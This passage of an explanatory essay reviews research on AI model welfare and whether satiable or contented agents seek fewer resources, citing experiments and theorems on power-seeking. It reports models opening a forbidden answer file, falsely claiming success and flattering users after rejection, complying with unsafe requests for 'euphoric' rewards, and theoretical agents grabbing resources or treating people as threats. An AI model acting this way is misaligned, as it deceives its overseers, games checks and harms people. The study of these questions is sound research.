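One of their measures is *experienced utility*, a term they take from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman for how good an experience is while it lasts. *Decision utility* reflects which option an agent chooses. The two can differ, much as liking and wanting can in rats. The warehouse agent might choose invoices over unloading trucks, yet report after an afternoon of each that unloading left it happier. Its choice about whether to lease the building depends on its decision utility.

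To measure experienced utility, the researchers placed two conversations in a model's context, formatted as if the model had taken part in both, and asked which had made it "more happy / less sad". They then gave each conversation a score, with a margin of uncertainty, chosen to best predict the model's answers. They also asked the model to rate its happiness from 1 to 7. Williams reports that the ratings and the comparisons correlated at 0.47 on average across 42 models, and agreed more closely in larger models.

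A ranking alone doesn't show whether the lowest-ranked conversations are bad or only less good, so the researchers estimated a zero point between the two. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the Center for AI Safety puts help with coding at +0.70, tedious tasks at −0.33, a conversation with a user in crisis at −1.34, and attempts to get round the model's safety rules at −1.63. On this measure, attempts to get round its safety rules are worse for the model than a conversation with a user in crisis.

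If conversations that score below zero are bad for a model in some functional sense, the model should tend to leave them. The researchers told models about a command that ends the conversation, and the models used it more often in conversations with low scores. Williams notes that the link was much stronger in some models than in others, and that it may have another cause. A model that has learned which topics are inappropriate might both end conversations about them and say that those conversations made it sad. The experiment did not test whether models do anything to get more of a good conversation.

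The euphorics come closer to such a test. These are inputs that the researchers optimised until a model preferred them as strongly as possible. For images, they began with random noise and adjusted the pixels over 500 steps. According to *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a walkthrough of the paper, the results still look like static to a person, but the models describe pandas, smiling faces and gardens. The models ranked these images above at least 97 per cent of a long list of text descriptions, including a cure for cancer. Their average self-reported happiness rose from 5.3 to 6.5 out of 7, even though the researchers optimised only for preference.

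In one experiment, a model picked one of four unlabelled options in each of 100 rounds and then saw an image from the set linked to that option. One set was euphoric, one contained pleasant ordinary pictures, one unpleasant ones, and one the reverse of euphoric. The model had to try each option in the first four rounds and then chose freely. Three versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, picked the euphoric option 61, 78 and 82 per cent of the time, compared with about 25 per cent expected by chance.

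If euphoria had left the models satisfied, their interest should have faded. A model that took a euphoric image in its first ten free rounds, then lost interest and chose at random, would have finished at about 33 per cent. All three finished far above this. But the models didn't have to give up anything for the images and had no better alternative, so the test doesn't show how much they would have sacrificed for another one. They also had no way to store images or secure a supply.

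When the researchers also promised models euphoric images in return for complying with unsafe requests, the models complied more often, though the increase was usually less than 10 percentage points and in most cases less than 5. *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks* (Gioino, 2026), a report in Fortune magazine, adds that a euphoric image made models less likely to end a conversation. This resembles the truck-unloading robot that dawdled to collect its bonus.

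One of the euphoric texts describes contentment. It lists sunlight, fresh bread and a loved one's hand, and ends with "at peace, now, in this moment, enough". The Center for AI Safety found that, in contrived comparisons, models chose the euphoric text over saving a human life. The models therefore placed a very high value on a description of having enough, but this did not make their other choices more modest.

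Euphoria also didn't appear to reduce the models' effort. They did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. But those tests are short and leave little room for easing off, so the results don't rule out the coasting that Carver's theory predicts in people after good progress.

### Frustration and the forbidden answer key

Steering and optimised images are artificial, and a model's ordinary experience might have weaker effects. Jhaveri and colleagues studied a more ordinary situation, in which a user keeps rejecting a model's work. They define functional welfare as the welfare-like behaviour and dispositions that vary with a model's representation of how well it is doing by its own goals. This combines two of the four senses of "satisfied". A model in a low state shows signs of distress because it represents itself as failing. The distress is the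 opposite of contentment, and the perceived failure is close to a lack of fulfilment.

They propose three tests before anyone credits a model with such a state:

- Different indicators, such as the tone of its replies, its self-reports and its activations, should move together.
- The state should predict behaviour outside the situation that produced it.
- If training has changed the state, the trained model should still differ from the original when both continue exactly the same conversation, so that a calmer writing style alone can't explain the difference.

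They applied the tests to Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. Another AI model rated the frustration in Gemma's final reply at 4.58 out of 10 after four rejections of its answers to ordinary requests, compared with 0.33 in matching conversations without rejection. All the indicators moved toward distress, but the situations that scored worst differed from one indicator to another. After a neutral message at the end, the rated frustration fell to almost nothing, but Gemma still reported bad feelings. The model only partly passed the first test.

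The researchers then gave the model a chance to misbehave. Depending on the scenario, it could claim to have solved an impossible puzzle, open a file of answers it was not supposed to read, agree with something false, or give up. It misbehaved 49 per cent of the time after seven neutral replies from the user and 65 per cent of the time after seven rejections. Almost all the increase came from opening the answer file, which became 38 percentage points more common.

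An answer key is a kind of resource, so this is the closest any of these experiments comes to testing acquisition. But seven rejections are good evidence that honest attempts will fail, so the rejected model would have more use for the key even if it had no emotional states. Nobody offered the key to a model whose answers the user had already accepted, which would have shown whether a comfortable model takes things it doesn't need.

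The internal measurements suggest that something besides this calculation is at work. Activity along the frustration and desperation vectors predicted misbehaviour even after the researchers adjusted for the number of rejections, while the frustration visible in the model's replies did not. Yet steering the model toward desperation reduced misbehaviour by 4 percentage points, and steering in a random direction had almost the same effect. In Claude, by contrast, steering toward desperation had raised misbehaviour to 72 per cent. Jhaveri and colleagues used small amounts of steering and regard their result as weak evidence against a causal role.

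Further training worked better. They trained copies of the model on its own correct solutions to arithmetic problems, narrated in either a calm or a neutral tone, along with examples in which it found and fixed a mistake. After the same histories of seven rejections, the copy trained on calm narration misbehaved 18.5 points less often than the original, and the copy trained on neutral narration 16.3 points less often, so the calm tone made little difference. The trained copies also behaved better after neutral replies, so most of the improvement was not specific to stress.

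Misbehaviour fell further in other copies. One trained to have a joyful personality misbehaved 29 percentage points less often on the same histories. Another, trained on synthetic documents that present failure in a better light, misbehaved 39 points less often. These were the only two copies in which rejection increased misbehaviour clearly less than it did in the original. Both were also worse at correcting errors. The joyful copy caught 25 per cent of planted mistakes, compared with 41 per cent for the original.

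The joyful copy is the closest example here of an agent that contentment has made less acquisitive. It leaves the answer key alone more often and seems calmer. But a model that had come to care less about right answers would also leave the key alone, and would let more mistakes through. It would have less to gain because its desire for success was weaker, not because it was joyful. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, and both copies come from a single training run.

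Jhaveri and colleagues would rather keep a model in a moderate range than make it as happy as possible. They associate low states with cheating and giving up, and high states with sycophancy and too much compliance.

### How a past state affects a later choice

Berg and Kaiser tested whether a state influences a model's choices after it has ended. The model "visited" two places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, six times each, and wrote a few sentences about each visit. For one zone, the researchers steered the model toward a positive or negative state. They then switched the steering off and asked the model which zone it would like to continue in.

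The steering also changed what the model wrote, so the model might have based its choice only on its own cheerful descriptions. In a second version, the model wrote all the text without steering, and the researchers applied steering only while it reprocessed the text about one of the zones. The text was the same with or without steering, and only the intermediate results that the model stores as it reads were different. In five of the seven models, more positive steering still made the model more likely to choose that zone, and stronger steering had a larger effect.

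These results help with the worry about persistence, because even if no emotion stays active inside a model, traces of an earlier one can remain in its stored calculations and affect what it does later. But the effect went in the same direction as in the preference test on Claude, since a good state drew the model back toward the place where it had occurred. If the warehouse agent had been in a good state each time it inspected the building next door, it would have a further reason to go back there and, if it could, to sign.

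The state may not belong to the model. Berg and Kaiser rewrote the visits so that a person called Maya made them, and steered the model while it processed them. This influenced the model's own choice about as much as steering during "its own" visits had. It also influenced the model's guess about where a third person, who had never been to either zone, would go. The state apparently became a good or bad property of the place that applied to anyone choosing where to go.

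Williams raises a related objection to the evidence as a whole. In people, a pleasant state is different from a preference, a judgement that something is valuable, a belief about how someone else feels, or an actor's portrayal of a feeling. An actor can follow a character's pain closely without feeling any. The emotion vectors in Claude function the same way whether the feelings belong to the assistant, the user or a character in a story, as you would expect if they represented emotions in general. Williams concludes that the experiments have found internal states that influence behaviour, but have not shown that these states play the role that pleasure and displeasure play in animals.

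Pleasure normally motivates an animal to get more of what caused it, or to prolong the feeling. Williams finds little direct evidence of this in the studies of emotion vectors, and none of the three studies under review tested whether models act to change their own internal states. Berg and Kaiser's self-steering experiment, which appeared four weeks later, did test this. They gave only one model tools to change its own internal state. It rarely restored a good state, but it switched off full-strength negative steering on about 35 per cent of turns, compared with about 7 per cent for random steering.

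If current models avoid bad states more reliably than they seek good ones, relieving distress could change their behaviour a good deal while adding pleasure changes it little. This would fit the results on blackmail and cheating, and it is another reason to attribute those results to reduced panic.

Han and colleagues (2026), whose study Williams describes, trained a small model to navigate a maze in which one symbol brought a reward and another a penalty. They extracted the activation patterns associated with each outcome and used them to steer the model on other tasks. Steering toward the reward pattern made the model more confident in its answers and more willing to comply with requests. Steering toward the penalty pattern made it show self-doubt and start again, sometimes in endless loops. The reward pattern thus seems to work more like a signal that things are going well and the model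 should carry on than like a sense of having enough, so an agent in that state would presumably continue a task it had already started, such as negotiating a lease.

### The missing test of resource acquisition

These studies measured which activity a model preferred, whether it blackmailed, cheated or flattered, when it ended a conversation, and which image or zone it returned to. None measured whether a contented model acquires fewer resources. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), by Tagliabue and Dung, comes near this question. It had models in a virtual environment weigh coins, something like a resource, against access to content they preferred. But it did not vary how contented the models were to test whether coins mattered less to more contented ones.

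The warehouse agent could be used to test whether calm only reduces panic or also makes resources worth less to the agent. Researchers could give it enough room for all its orders, with no deadline or threat of replacement, and let it rent the building next door by honest means at a range of prices. They would run this situation with the agent steered toward calm, without steering, and with equally strong steering in a random direction. If calm only reduces panic, the agent should rent as often as it does without steering, since it has nothing to panic about. If calm makes resources worth less to it, the highest price it will pay should fall. The researchers would also have to check that it still ships its orders on time, because an agent that had lost interest in its whole job would rent less space too.

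## Preferences that can be fully met

How much the warehouse agent values the building next door depends on how the agent's utility changes as it gets more space. A miserable agent whose utility stops rising at 100 boxes will usually be a better neighbour than a cheerful one that keeps stockpiling, but a goal that ends at 100 boxes can still give an agent reasons to acquire far more than the boxes need.

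### Four utility curves

Let r be the number of buildings the agent controls, where half a building counts as 0.5. Its utility could depend on r in at least four ways:

- *Flat after a point.* Utility equals r up to one building and stays at 1 from then on.
- *Bounded but always rising.* Utility is 1 − e^(−r), where e is about 2.718. It gets closer and closer to 1 but never reaches it.
- *Logarithmic.* Utility is ln(1 + r), where ln is the natural logarithm. It rises ever more slowly but eventually passes any number.
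- *Linear.* Utility equals r, so every building adds as much as the one before.

Only the flat curve describes satiable preferences. A utility can have a ceiling and diminishing gains and still rise at every point. On the curve 1 − e^(−r), ten buildings give a utility of about 0.99995. An eleventh adds only 0.00003, but an agent will take it if it gives up nothing in return. Satiable preferences also don't require each gain to be smaller than the last. If a customer accepts only complete sets of 100 boxes, the hundredth box is worth more than the first 99 together.

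The curves differ most in practice when taking more space has a downside for the agent. If each building comes with paperwork that lowers the agent's utility by 0.001, the agent expands until the space in another building would add less than that.

| Utility curve | Gain from the second building | Gain from the eleventh | Buildings wanted at a price of 0.001 | At a price of 0.0001 | If space is free |
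|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat after a point | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1, then indifferent |
| Bounded but always rising | 0.23 | 0.00003 | 6.9 | 9.2 | No limit |
| Logarithmic | 0.41 | 0.087 | 999 | 9,999 | No limit |
| Linear | 1 | 1 | No limit | No limit | No limit |

As long as space has a price, the bounded agent behaves much like the satiable one. Each time the price falls tenfold, the bounded agent wants only 2.3 more buildings, whereas the logarithmic agent wants about ten times as many. If space becomes free, neither the bounded nor the logarithmic agent ever stops wanting more, and Bostrom expects technology to keep making resources cheaper to acquire.

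For the agent to refuse a trade, it must also be giving up something other than space. Trading one building for two leaves it with more space, so it accepts as long as its utility still rises with space, however small the gain.

*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to have a bounded utility curve, on which w dollars of wealth give a utility of 1 − e^(−0.01w). At $1,000 the utility is 0.99995, so all the other wealth in the universe would add less than 0.00005. The main purpose is to make modest, reliable pay more attractive than a risky bid for power. The paper acknowledges that such a system would still prefer more resources to fewer. It argues that a system with no interest in acquiring resources would plausibly be better but would probably be very hard to achieve, because acquiring resources helps with many training tasks and training is therefore likely to reinforce that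 interest.

The paper also warns against assuming that an agent whose utility curve flattens will work less hard as it gets richer. Utility differences describe the agent's choices between gambles, but they don't show how much effort it will make to get from $1,000 to $1,001. People tend to work less for an extra dollar once they are rich because they mind the effort, but an AI may not mind it.

### One endless preference among many

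The diver who needed oxygen also wanted to improve the world. That preference could never be fully met, so the diver was insatiable overall. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI with many preferences also to be insatiable, for the same reason.

Suppose the warehouse agent wants 100 boxes, clean trucks and an ever more accurate map of the city. The boxes cost $20 a week, the trucks cost $10, and any further money improves the map a little. If the agent pays for the boxes and trucks first, it spends 40 per cent of a $50 weekly budget on the map, and 97 per cent of a $1,000 budget. Two of its three preferences are satiable, but the richer it gets, the more it behaves like an agent that wants only a better map.

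Yudkowsky and Soares add that the messier an AI's goals are, the more likely it is that at least one is difficult or impossible to satisfy. If each preference independently had a 95 per cent chance of being satiable, the chance that all of an agent's preferences were satiable would be 36 per cent with 20 preferences and 0.6 per cent with 100. The preferences of a trained system probably aren't independent, since the same training shapes them all, so the real chance could be much higher.

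Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* describes a practical form of the problem. Developers might give an AI the things it wants that are easy to provide, such as a high score on each task. But if these easily met wants make up 90 per cent of its motivation and a dangerous ambition makes up the rest, meeting them means that the ambition largely determines what the AI does. Similarly, a government that feeds its opponents gives them more time to organise a rebellion. The easily met wants still have some influence, because the AI could lose what it has been getting if its developers catch it misbehaving.

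The argument from one endless preference assumes that preferences add up, so that satisfying any one of them further raises the total. An agent could instead judge its situation by its least satisfied preference. If the boxes could never score above 1, the agent would then gain nothing by improving a map that already scored 1. Capping the total would have the same effect. But either remedy requires control over how the agent's preferences combine, and Yudkowsky and Soares say in *It’s Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, another page of their supplement, that nobody knows how to reliably give any goal to an AI built with modern techniques.

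A collection of preferences varied enough to make an endless one likely is also likely to include some that count against acquisition. If the agent wants to stay on good terms with the neighbours, it has a reason not to take the building they hoped to use, unless a better map matters more to it. Whether such a restraint holds depends on how strong it is relative to the agent's other preferences. Yudkowsky and Soares would point to chimpanzees, which many people care about and try to protect, but which are endangered because people also want land and wood.

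### Doubt about the hundredth box

An agent that wants nothing except 100 boxes might still never stop working. Bostrom made this argument in *Superintelligence* (2014) using an AI that makes paperclips. If the AI has to make at least a million, it can't be completely certain that it has, so it makes more. If the goal is exactly a million, making extra paperclips would miss the goal, but the AI can still recount them, inspect each one, and build computers to work out what it might have overlooked. Accepting any number between 999,000 and 1,001,000 doesn't help, because the AI could still be wrong about being within the range. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, makes the same point about a goal of only ten paperclips.

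This argument shows that the agent has *a* reason to continue, but says little about how strong the reason is. Take an agent whose utility is 1 if it has 100 boxes and 0 if it doesn't. It is 99.9 per cent sure that it has them, so its expected utility is 0.999. A second scanner would let it find and correct nine out of ten possible shortages, which would make it 99.99 per cent sure. The gain is

0.9999 − 0.999 = 0.0009.

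The agent buys the scanner if it has to give up less than 0.0009 of utility to do so, and stops if it has to give up more. Let the agent also have a slight preference for keeping its account full, worth 0.00001 of utility per dollar. The scanner is then worth $90 to it, so it would pay $60 but not $120. The next tenfold reduction in doubt, from 99.99 to 99.999 per cent, is worth $9, and the one after that 90 cents. Because the agent has only 0.001 of utility left to gain, all the checks it could ever make are worth at most $100 together, and it won't lease a building for thousands of dollars to settle its doubts.

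Counting is useful here only because the agent can act on the result. If it couldn't replace a missing box, counting would be useless, since the agent wants boxes and doesn't separately care about knowing whether it has them. Repeated counts also help less than the calculation suggests if they share a fault. For example, a scanner that mistakes a crate of rags for a box will make the same mistake the next day.

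But the agent stops only because it cares about something besides the boxes. If it puts no value on money, its owner's budget or the neighbours, it may lose nothing it values by checking again, and Bostrom's conclusion follows. Bostrom makes his argument conditional on the agent having nothing relevant to lose. Even a satiable agent that does value money can spend a great deal if it gives money very little weight relative to the boxes. If each dollar counted a million times less, the same gain of 0.0009 would justify spending $90 million.

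Checking can also put the boxes at risk. If seizing the building next door carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of a lawsuit in which the agent lost its boxes, the expected loss would be about 0.001, more than the 0.0009 gained. Even an agent that cared only about boxes would leave the building alone. This risk protects the neighbours less as the agent becomes more powerful, because fewer people could take its boxes away.

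### Keeping the boxes for ever

An agent may want to keep its 100 boxes, which gives it a reason to guard them. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI whose only goal is to paint a particular car red. Once the car is red, the AI could still build defences so that nobody ever paints it blue. If it wanted to defend something until the end of time, it could use vast amounts of matter to prepare for aliens that might arrive millions of years later.

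How much guarding is worth depends heavily on how long the goal lasts. Suppose a fire has a 0.1 per cent chance of destroying the boxes each year, and better sprinklers would cut this to 0.01 per cent. For an agent that needs the boxes to survive one year, the sprinklers raise the chance of success by 0.0009, as much as the scanner does. For an agent that needs the same 100 boxes to survive 1,000 years, they raise it from 37 to 90 per cent, a gain of 0.54, which is about 600 times as large.

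If the agent wants never to lose the 100 boxes, no fixed level of safety is enough, because any constant yearly risk, however small, means it will almost certainly lose them eventually. To have a real chance of keeping them for ever, it must keep reducing the risk fast enough that the yearly risks add up to a finite total. For example, if the risk started at 0.1 per cent and halved each year, the total would stay below 0.2 per cent. If each halving required more guards, walls and lookouts than the last, the agent would need unlimited resources to protect the boxes.

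This reasoning applies fully only if a single loss ruins everything. An agent might instead value each year with the boxes separately, and value later years less. With a discount factor of 0.9 per year, the sprinklers would raise its total utility by less than 1 per cent. Discounting makes protection worth much less, as it did for the agent that guarded its own reward.

Unlike fires, rivals respond to defences. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI might see people as a threat even if they had no interest in the resources it wanted, because people could build a rival superintelligence that did want them. If the rival armed itself in response to the AI's defences, the AI would have to use more resources just to stay as safe as before.

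### A very high satiation point

A preference that can be fully met can also be hard to meet. Yudkowsky and Soares consider an AI that would be content to stop at a single solar system or galaxy. It would leave most of the universe alone, but it would begin on Earth, and the simplest way to reach the rest of its target might be to use up Earth's resources first. It could achieve its goal without killing anyone, but if it didn't care about people, it might not bother to spare them.

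A satiation point restrains an agent only once it is within reach, and it may be hard to tell from the goal alone how far away that point is. A single correct proof fully satisfies an agent that wants to prove a theorem, but nobody may know in advance how much computing the proof will take. Benson-Tilsen and Soares mention an example from Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, in which an AI is set to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was then unproved. Minsky speculated that the AI might consume the Earth to build supercomputers that could search for proofs more efficiently.

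For ordinary tasks, this is the easiest problem to deal with. A warehouse owner can work out that 100 boxes take up much less space than one building. The risk is greater with research goals whose resource requirements are unknown, and with goals that emerge in training, where nobody chose the target number.

### Costs, deadlines and limits

An obvious fix for the scanner problem is to penalise the agent for the resources it uses. If 100 boxes take 100 units of resources and the scanner takes one, a penalty of 0.001 of utility per unit works well. The agent still gets the boxes, at a penalty of 0.1, but doesn't buy the scanner, because the penalty of 0.001 exceeds the gain of 0.0009. At 0.0001 per unit, it buys the scanner too. At 0.01 per unit, the penalty for the boxes is slightly more than they are worth, so the agent does nothing. The right penalty also depends on the goal. If the boxes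 had to survive for 1,000 years, the agent would still buy sprinklers worth 0.54 at a penalty of 0.001, or even 0.1.

An agent can also avoid a penalty on the effort or resources it uses. If the penalty counts only the agent's own use, the agent can hire a contractor or, as *Can we just make it lazy?* argues about an agent that dislikes effort, build a harder-working AI to do the job. The penalty also becomes less effective as the agent becomes more capable. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness* points out that a smarter agent with better resources gets more done with the same effort, so a penalty on effort that limits today's system to running one warehouse might let a later system run a hundred.

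A deadline works best against an agent's wish to protect what it has achieved. If the goal is to have 100 boxes at six o'clock on Friday, nothing the agent does after six can affect whether it succeeded, so guarding or recounting the boxes then is worthless. *Superintelligence 12* notes that short time horizons should make long-term investments in infrastructure less valuable. Every reason to acquire resources still applies until the deadline, though, and a fast agent could do a great deal in that time. The agent might also doubt its clock. If it sees a one-in-a-million chance that it is still Thursday, it can gain at most a millionth of its utility by continuing to check, but that is reason enough if checking has no downside.

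Asking for the boxes "as soon as possible" makes the agent hurry but sets no date after which a missing box stops mattering. An owner who needs boxes every Friday will set many deadlines, and an agent that cares about the later ones has a reason to prepare for them now, as the agent with the growing quota does.

Another repair is to give the agent a goal about its own estimate, such as being at least 99 per cent sure that it has 100 boxes. An agent that is 99.9 per cent sure has already met this goal and doesn't need the scanner. But it now has a reason to switch off a scanner that might report a missing box. An agent that wanted the boxes themselves would gain nothing from this self-deception. The repair stops the remaining doubt from mattering but brings back wireheading, and an agent that wants to stay sure still has a reason to protect its estimate, though not the boxes.

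Designers could also limit the agent's scope, but it matters whether they limit what it cares about or what it may do. An agent that cares only about its own warehouse treats the rest of the street as raw material. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, the world consists of separate regions, and an agent takes the resources of any region it is indifferent to whenever it gains more resources than it uses up.

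Commenters on *Superintelligence 12* suggest limiting the AI's actions instead, such as by giving it a fixed amount of energy or computing, or a boundary it must not cross. One proposes telling it to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing people or preventing the world from going on as usual. The commenter argues that an AI that couldn't understand this couldn't understand "make 10 paperclips" either. That is probably right, but the chapter's argument doesn't depend on the AI misunderstanding its instructions. An AI may know what people meant and still pursue the goal it actually has, so the limit must become part of that goal.

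Unlike the other repairs, limits on energy or total resource use can cover everything the agent wants. A deadline for the boxes, for example, doesn't limit the agent's endless wish for a better map.

### A small prize and free resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that when an agent in their model can collect resources from a region it doesn't care about, and loses nothing by doing so, at least one of its best plans involves collecting them. If the resources allow a better outcome than the agent could reach without them, *every* best plan does.

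A box-keeper that is certain it has its boxes, and will have them for as long as it wants them, is in the first situation and is indifferent to a free building. The model leaves out uncertainty, but the same reasoning applies if we replace utility with expected utility. If a box-keeper has any doubt about its boxes and the building would help reduce that doubt, it is in the second situation and strictly prefers to take the building.

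A further theorem shows that an agent that cares somewhat about the region still takes the resources if it would gain more from them than the most it could lose by changing things there. Satiability limits the possible gain. When the box-keeper is 99.9 per cent sure of meeting its goal, nothing it could acquire is worth more than 0.001 to it. If taking the neighbours' building would lose it goodwill worth 0.002, it leaves the building alone. For an agent with linear utility, a large enough amount of resources would outweigh any fixed loss.

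People's surroundings probably have some value to an agent that can still use resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares estimate that each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and that living matter on an average square metre stores about 100 million more. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a powerful AI would lose little by leaving humanity alone, but it would still lose something, so it would need a reason to do so. A weak reason is enough for a satiable agent that is nearly sure of its goal, but that reason has to come from something other than the preference for boxes.

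## What theorems about power imply for agents that are easy to please

An owner who knows what the warehouse agent wants can work out how much a second building is worth to it. Developers often don't know what a trained system wants, so several researchers have tried to prove what an agent will do regardless of its goals. Tarsney's theorems apply to both satiable and insatiable agents, and they show that an agent that finds most outcomes acceptable may want a different kind of power from one that accepts only one.

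### Power as a choice of lotteries

Tarsney describes an agent's situation as a *decision tree*. The agent chooses the branch at some forks, and chance determines it at others, with known probabilities. Every path ends at one of a finite list of outcomes. A plan for every fork the agent might reach gives each outcome a definite probability, and Tarsney calls this set of probabilities a *lottery*. By choosing a plan, the agent chooses a lottery, and it has more power when it can choose from a larger set of lotteries.

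Suppose the warehouse can end the year empty, with 100 boxes or with 200. If the three outcomes are equally likely and the agent can't influence them, only one lottery is available to it. Now suppose a contract lets the agent move up to 10 percentage points of probability from any outcome to any other. It can keep the old lottery by not using the contract, or choose from many new ones.

Tarsney represents ignorance about the agent's goals by drawing its utility function at random. The draw must not favour any outcome over another or rule out any utility function in advance, and it must have zero probability of producing an agent that is indifferent between all the outcomes. He assumes nothing else, so the draw could produce mostly agents that are easy to please or mostly ones that are hard to please.

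His Proposition 1 concerns a choice between two situations, one of which offers every lottery the other does and some extra ones. The random agent is more likely to choose the situation with more lotteries. It can't lose by doing so, and under some utility functions an extra lottery is better than all the shared ones. Agents that don't prefer any extra lottery to the best shared one choose between the two situations at random.

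Proposition 2 is stronger. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, as the contract does, the agent chooses the larger set with probability 1. This is because the agent can now improve on its previous best lottery by moving a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. The box-keeper would move it from the empty warehouse to 100 boxes, and an agent that hated boxes would do the opposite. Only an agent that is indifferent between all three outcomes gains nothing.

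This proof holds even if more is not always better. The box-keeper puts no value on the second hundred boxes, but the contract still raises its chance of having enough from 67 to 77 per cent. Tarsney adds that any agent with a preference between outcomes would accept a small enough risk of a bad result to gain power of this kind.

The proposition doesn't cover a box-keeper that is already certain of its boxes. The probability of an empty warehouse is then zero and can't be reduced, so no larger set can extend its position in every direction. If the box-keeper has even a slight doubt, the proposition may apply again, but removing that doubt, like recounting the boxes, is worth very little.

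Real choices also seldom, if ever, fit the condition, as Tarsney accepts. A lease ties up money the agent could have spent elsewhere, so it closes off some lotteries while opening others. Survival fits fairly well, because an agent that survives can usually do nothing and get much the same result as if it no longer existed. Free information fits too, since an agent can always ignore it. Tarsney considers the link to money, energy and computing weaker, because one has to idealise a good deal to suppose that they help with *every* possible end.

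### Ruling out one outcome or making one likelier

In many pairs of situations, each offers lotteries that the other lacks. Tarsney's Proposition 5 shows that no measure of power can rank every situation, including such pairs, in a way that predicts which of two situations a random agent is more likely to choose.

His proof compares two kinds of power, which in the warehouse could be two contracts. An insurance contract lets the agent choose one outcome to rule out, leaving the other two equally likely. A supply contract lets it choose one outcome to have a probability of 3/5, leaving each of the others with 1/5.

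Three agents might consider these contracts. The box-keeper gives an empty warehouse a utility of 0, and 100 or 200 boxes a utility of 1. The stockpiler gives the three outcomes 0, 0.5 and 1. A third agent needs 200 boxes for an order and has no use for fewer, so it gives them 0, 0 and 1. Their expected utilities are:

| Agent | No control | Rule one outcome out | Make one outcome likelier | Full control |
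|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box-keeper, needs 100 | 2/3 | 1 | 4/5 | 1 |
| Stockpiler | 1/2 | 3/4 | 7/10 | 1 |
| Box-keeper, needs 200 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 3/5 | 1 |

The first box-keeper is what Tarsney calls "easy to please". Only one outcome is bad for it, so it prefers insurance. The agent that needs 200 boxes is "hard to please". Ruling out one bad outcome still leaves it with another, so it prefers the supply contract. Tarsney's conditions allow a random draw to produce almost entirely agents of either kind, so no ranking of the two contracts can be right for every draw.

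All three agents are better off with either contract than with no control. Satiable preferences can change which kind of power an agent wants, but the agent still has a reason to want some.

Satiable agents aren't necessarily easy to please either. The box-keeper that needs 200 is satiable, yet it is the hardest of the three to please, while the stockpiler makes the same choice as the box-keeper that needs 100. If the worst outcome has utility 0, the best has 1 and the middle one has *m*, insurance has an expected utility of (1 + *m*)/2 and the supply contract has (3 + *m*)/5, so insurance is better whenever *m* is above 1/3. If we drew each agent's three utilities independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, two-thirds of agents would prefer insurance, but a different method of drawing them would give a different share.

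Being easy to please has more effect on when an agent stops wanting power. The first box-keeper would gain nothing from full control once it has its insurance, while the agent that needs 200 boxes would still gain 0.4 from full control after signing its preferred contract.

Being easy to please also affects how much agents get in each other's way. Tarsney points out that one agent's power, in his sense, need not reduce another's. If each friend in a group would go along with any pizza another suggested, every one of them has complete power over the order. People who won't defer are more likely to clash. If ten of them each insist on a different pizza, at most one can have their way, but if each only vetoes one pizza from a menu of a hundred, at least ninety remain. Easy-to-please agents that only need to rule out a few outcomes could therefore coexist more easily, unless people need one of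 those outcomes, such as switching an agent off, to remain possible.

### Satisficers that stay alive

Tarsney's agents always choose the option with the highest expected utility. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends earlier results about power to agents that choose in other ways, including satisficers. One of its examples, based on the video game Pac-Man, has three possible endings: a ghost kills Pac-Man, or he survives and reaches either a cherry or an apple. Staying alive counts as seeking power because it keeps two endings open, while dying leaves only one.

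The satisficer in these theorems picks at random, with equal chances, from all the options whose expected utility reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 3 and three endings have utilities of 10, 5 and 0. There are six ways to assign these utilities to the endings, and in each the satisficer is equally likely to pick the ending worth 10 or the one worth 5.

| Utility of dying | Number of arrangements | Maximiser's chance of staying alive | Satisficer's chance of staying alive |
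|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The maximiser favours staying alive in four arrangements and dying in two. The satisficer favours staying alive in two, never favours dying, and is evenly split in the other four. (Turner and Tadepalli's caption puts the share that strictly favours survival at two-thirds for both, but their own numbers for the satisficer give one-third.)

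The general version of the theorem applies when one set of outcomes contains n copies of another, as two living endings contain two copies of a single dead one. At least n times as many arrangements of utilities over the outcomes then favour the larger set as favour the smaller. This holds for any agent whose choices depend only on the expected utilities of its options, including satisficers and agents that *minimise* utility.

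The theorem covers so many rules that it gives little information about the effect of being satisfied with enough. Across the six arrangements, each ending has each utility equally often, so a rule based only on utilities must choose each ending equally often. Two of the three endings involve staying alive, so the average is two-thirds. That average is the same for any threshold up to 10, and for an agent that picks an ending uniformly at random.

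Choosing an outcome at random is different from choosing each action at random. Turner and Tadepalli compare it to driving to a randomly chosen destination rather than turning the steering wheel at random. A satisficer that has settled on the cherry still has to avoid the ghost, just as the driver still has to keep the car on the road.

The result also depends on how the satisficer chooses between acceptable options. Suppose it takes the easiest acceptable ending, and dying is the easiest. Dying is acceptable in four of the six arrangements, so the satisficer dies in four and survives in two. This reverses the earlier tendency, even though the threshold is the same. Similarly, a warehouse agent that keeps its current building whenever it is good enough would leave the building next door alone more often than an agent that picks at random among all the acceptable ones.

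The count doesn't measure what an agent would give up for power, either. A maximiser that gains from the building has a reason to pay for it. A satisficer whose present position is good enough need not pay, but it won't mind paying if the result still reaches its threshold, just as the Pac-Man satisficer chooses an ending worth 5 as readily as one worth 10. It might lease the building by chance, and it will lease it on purpose if no other option is good enough. This leaves open whether a satisficer would remain one if it could rewrite itself.

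### What random goals leave out

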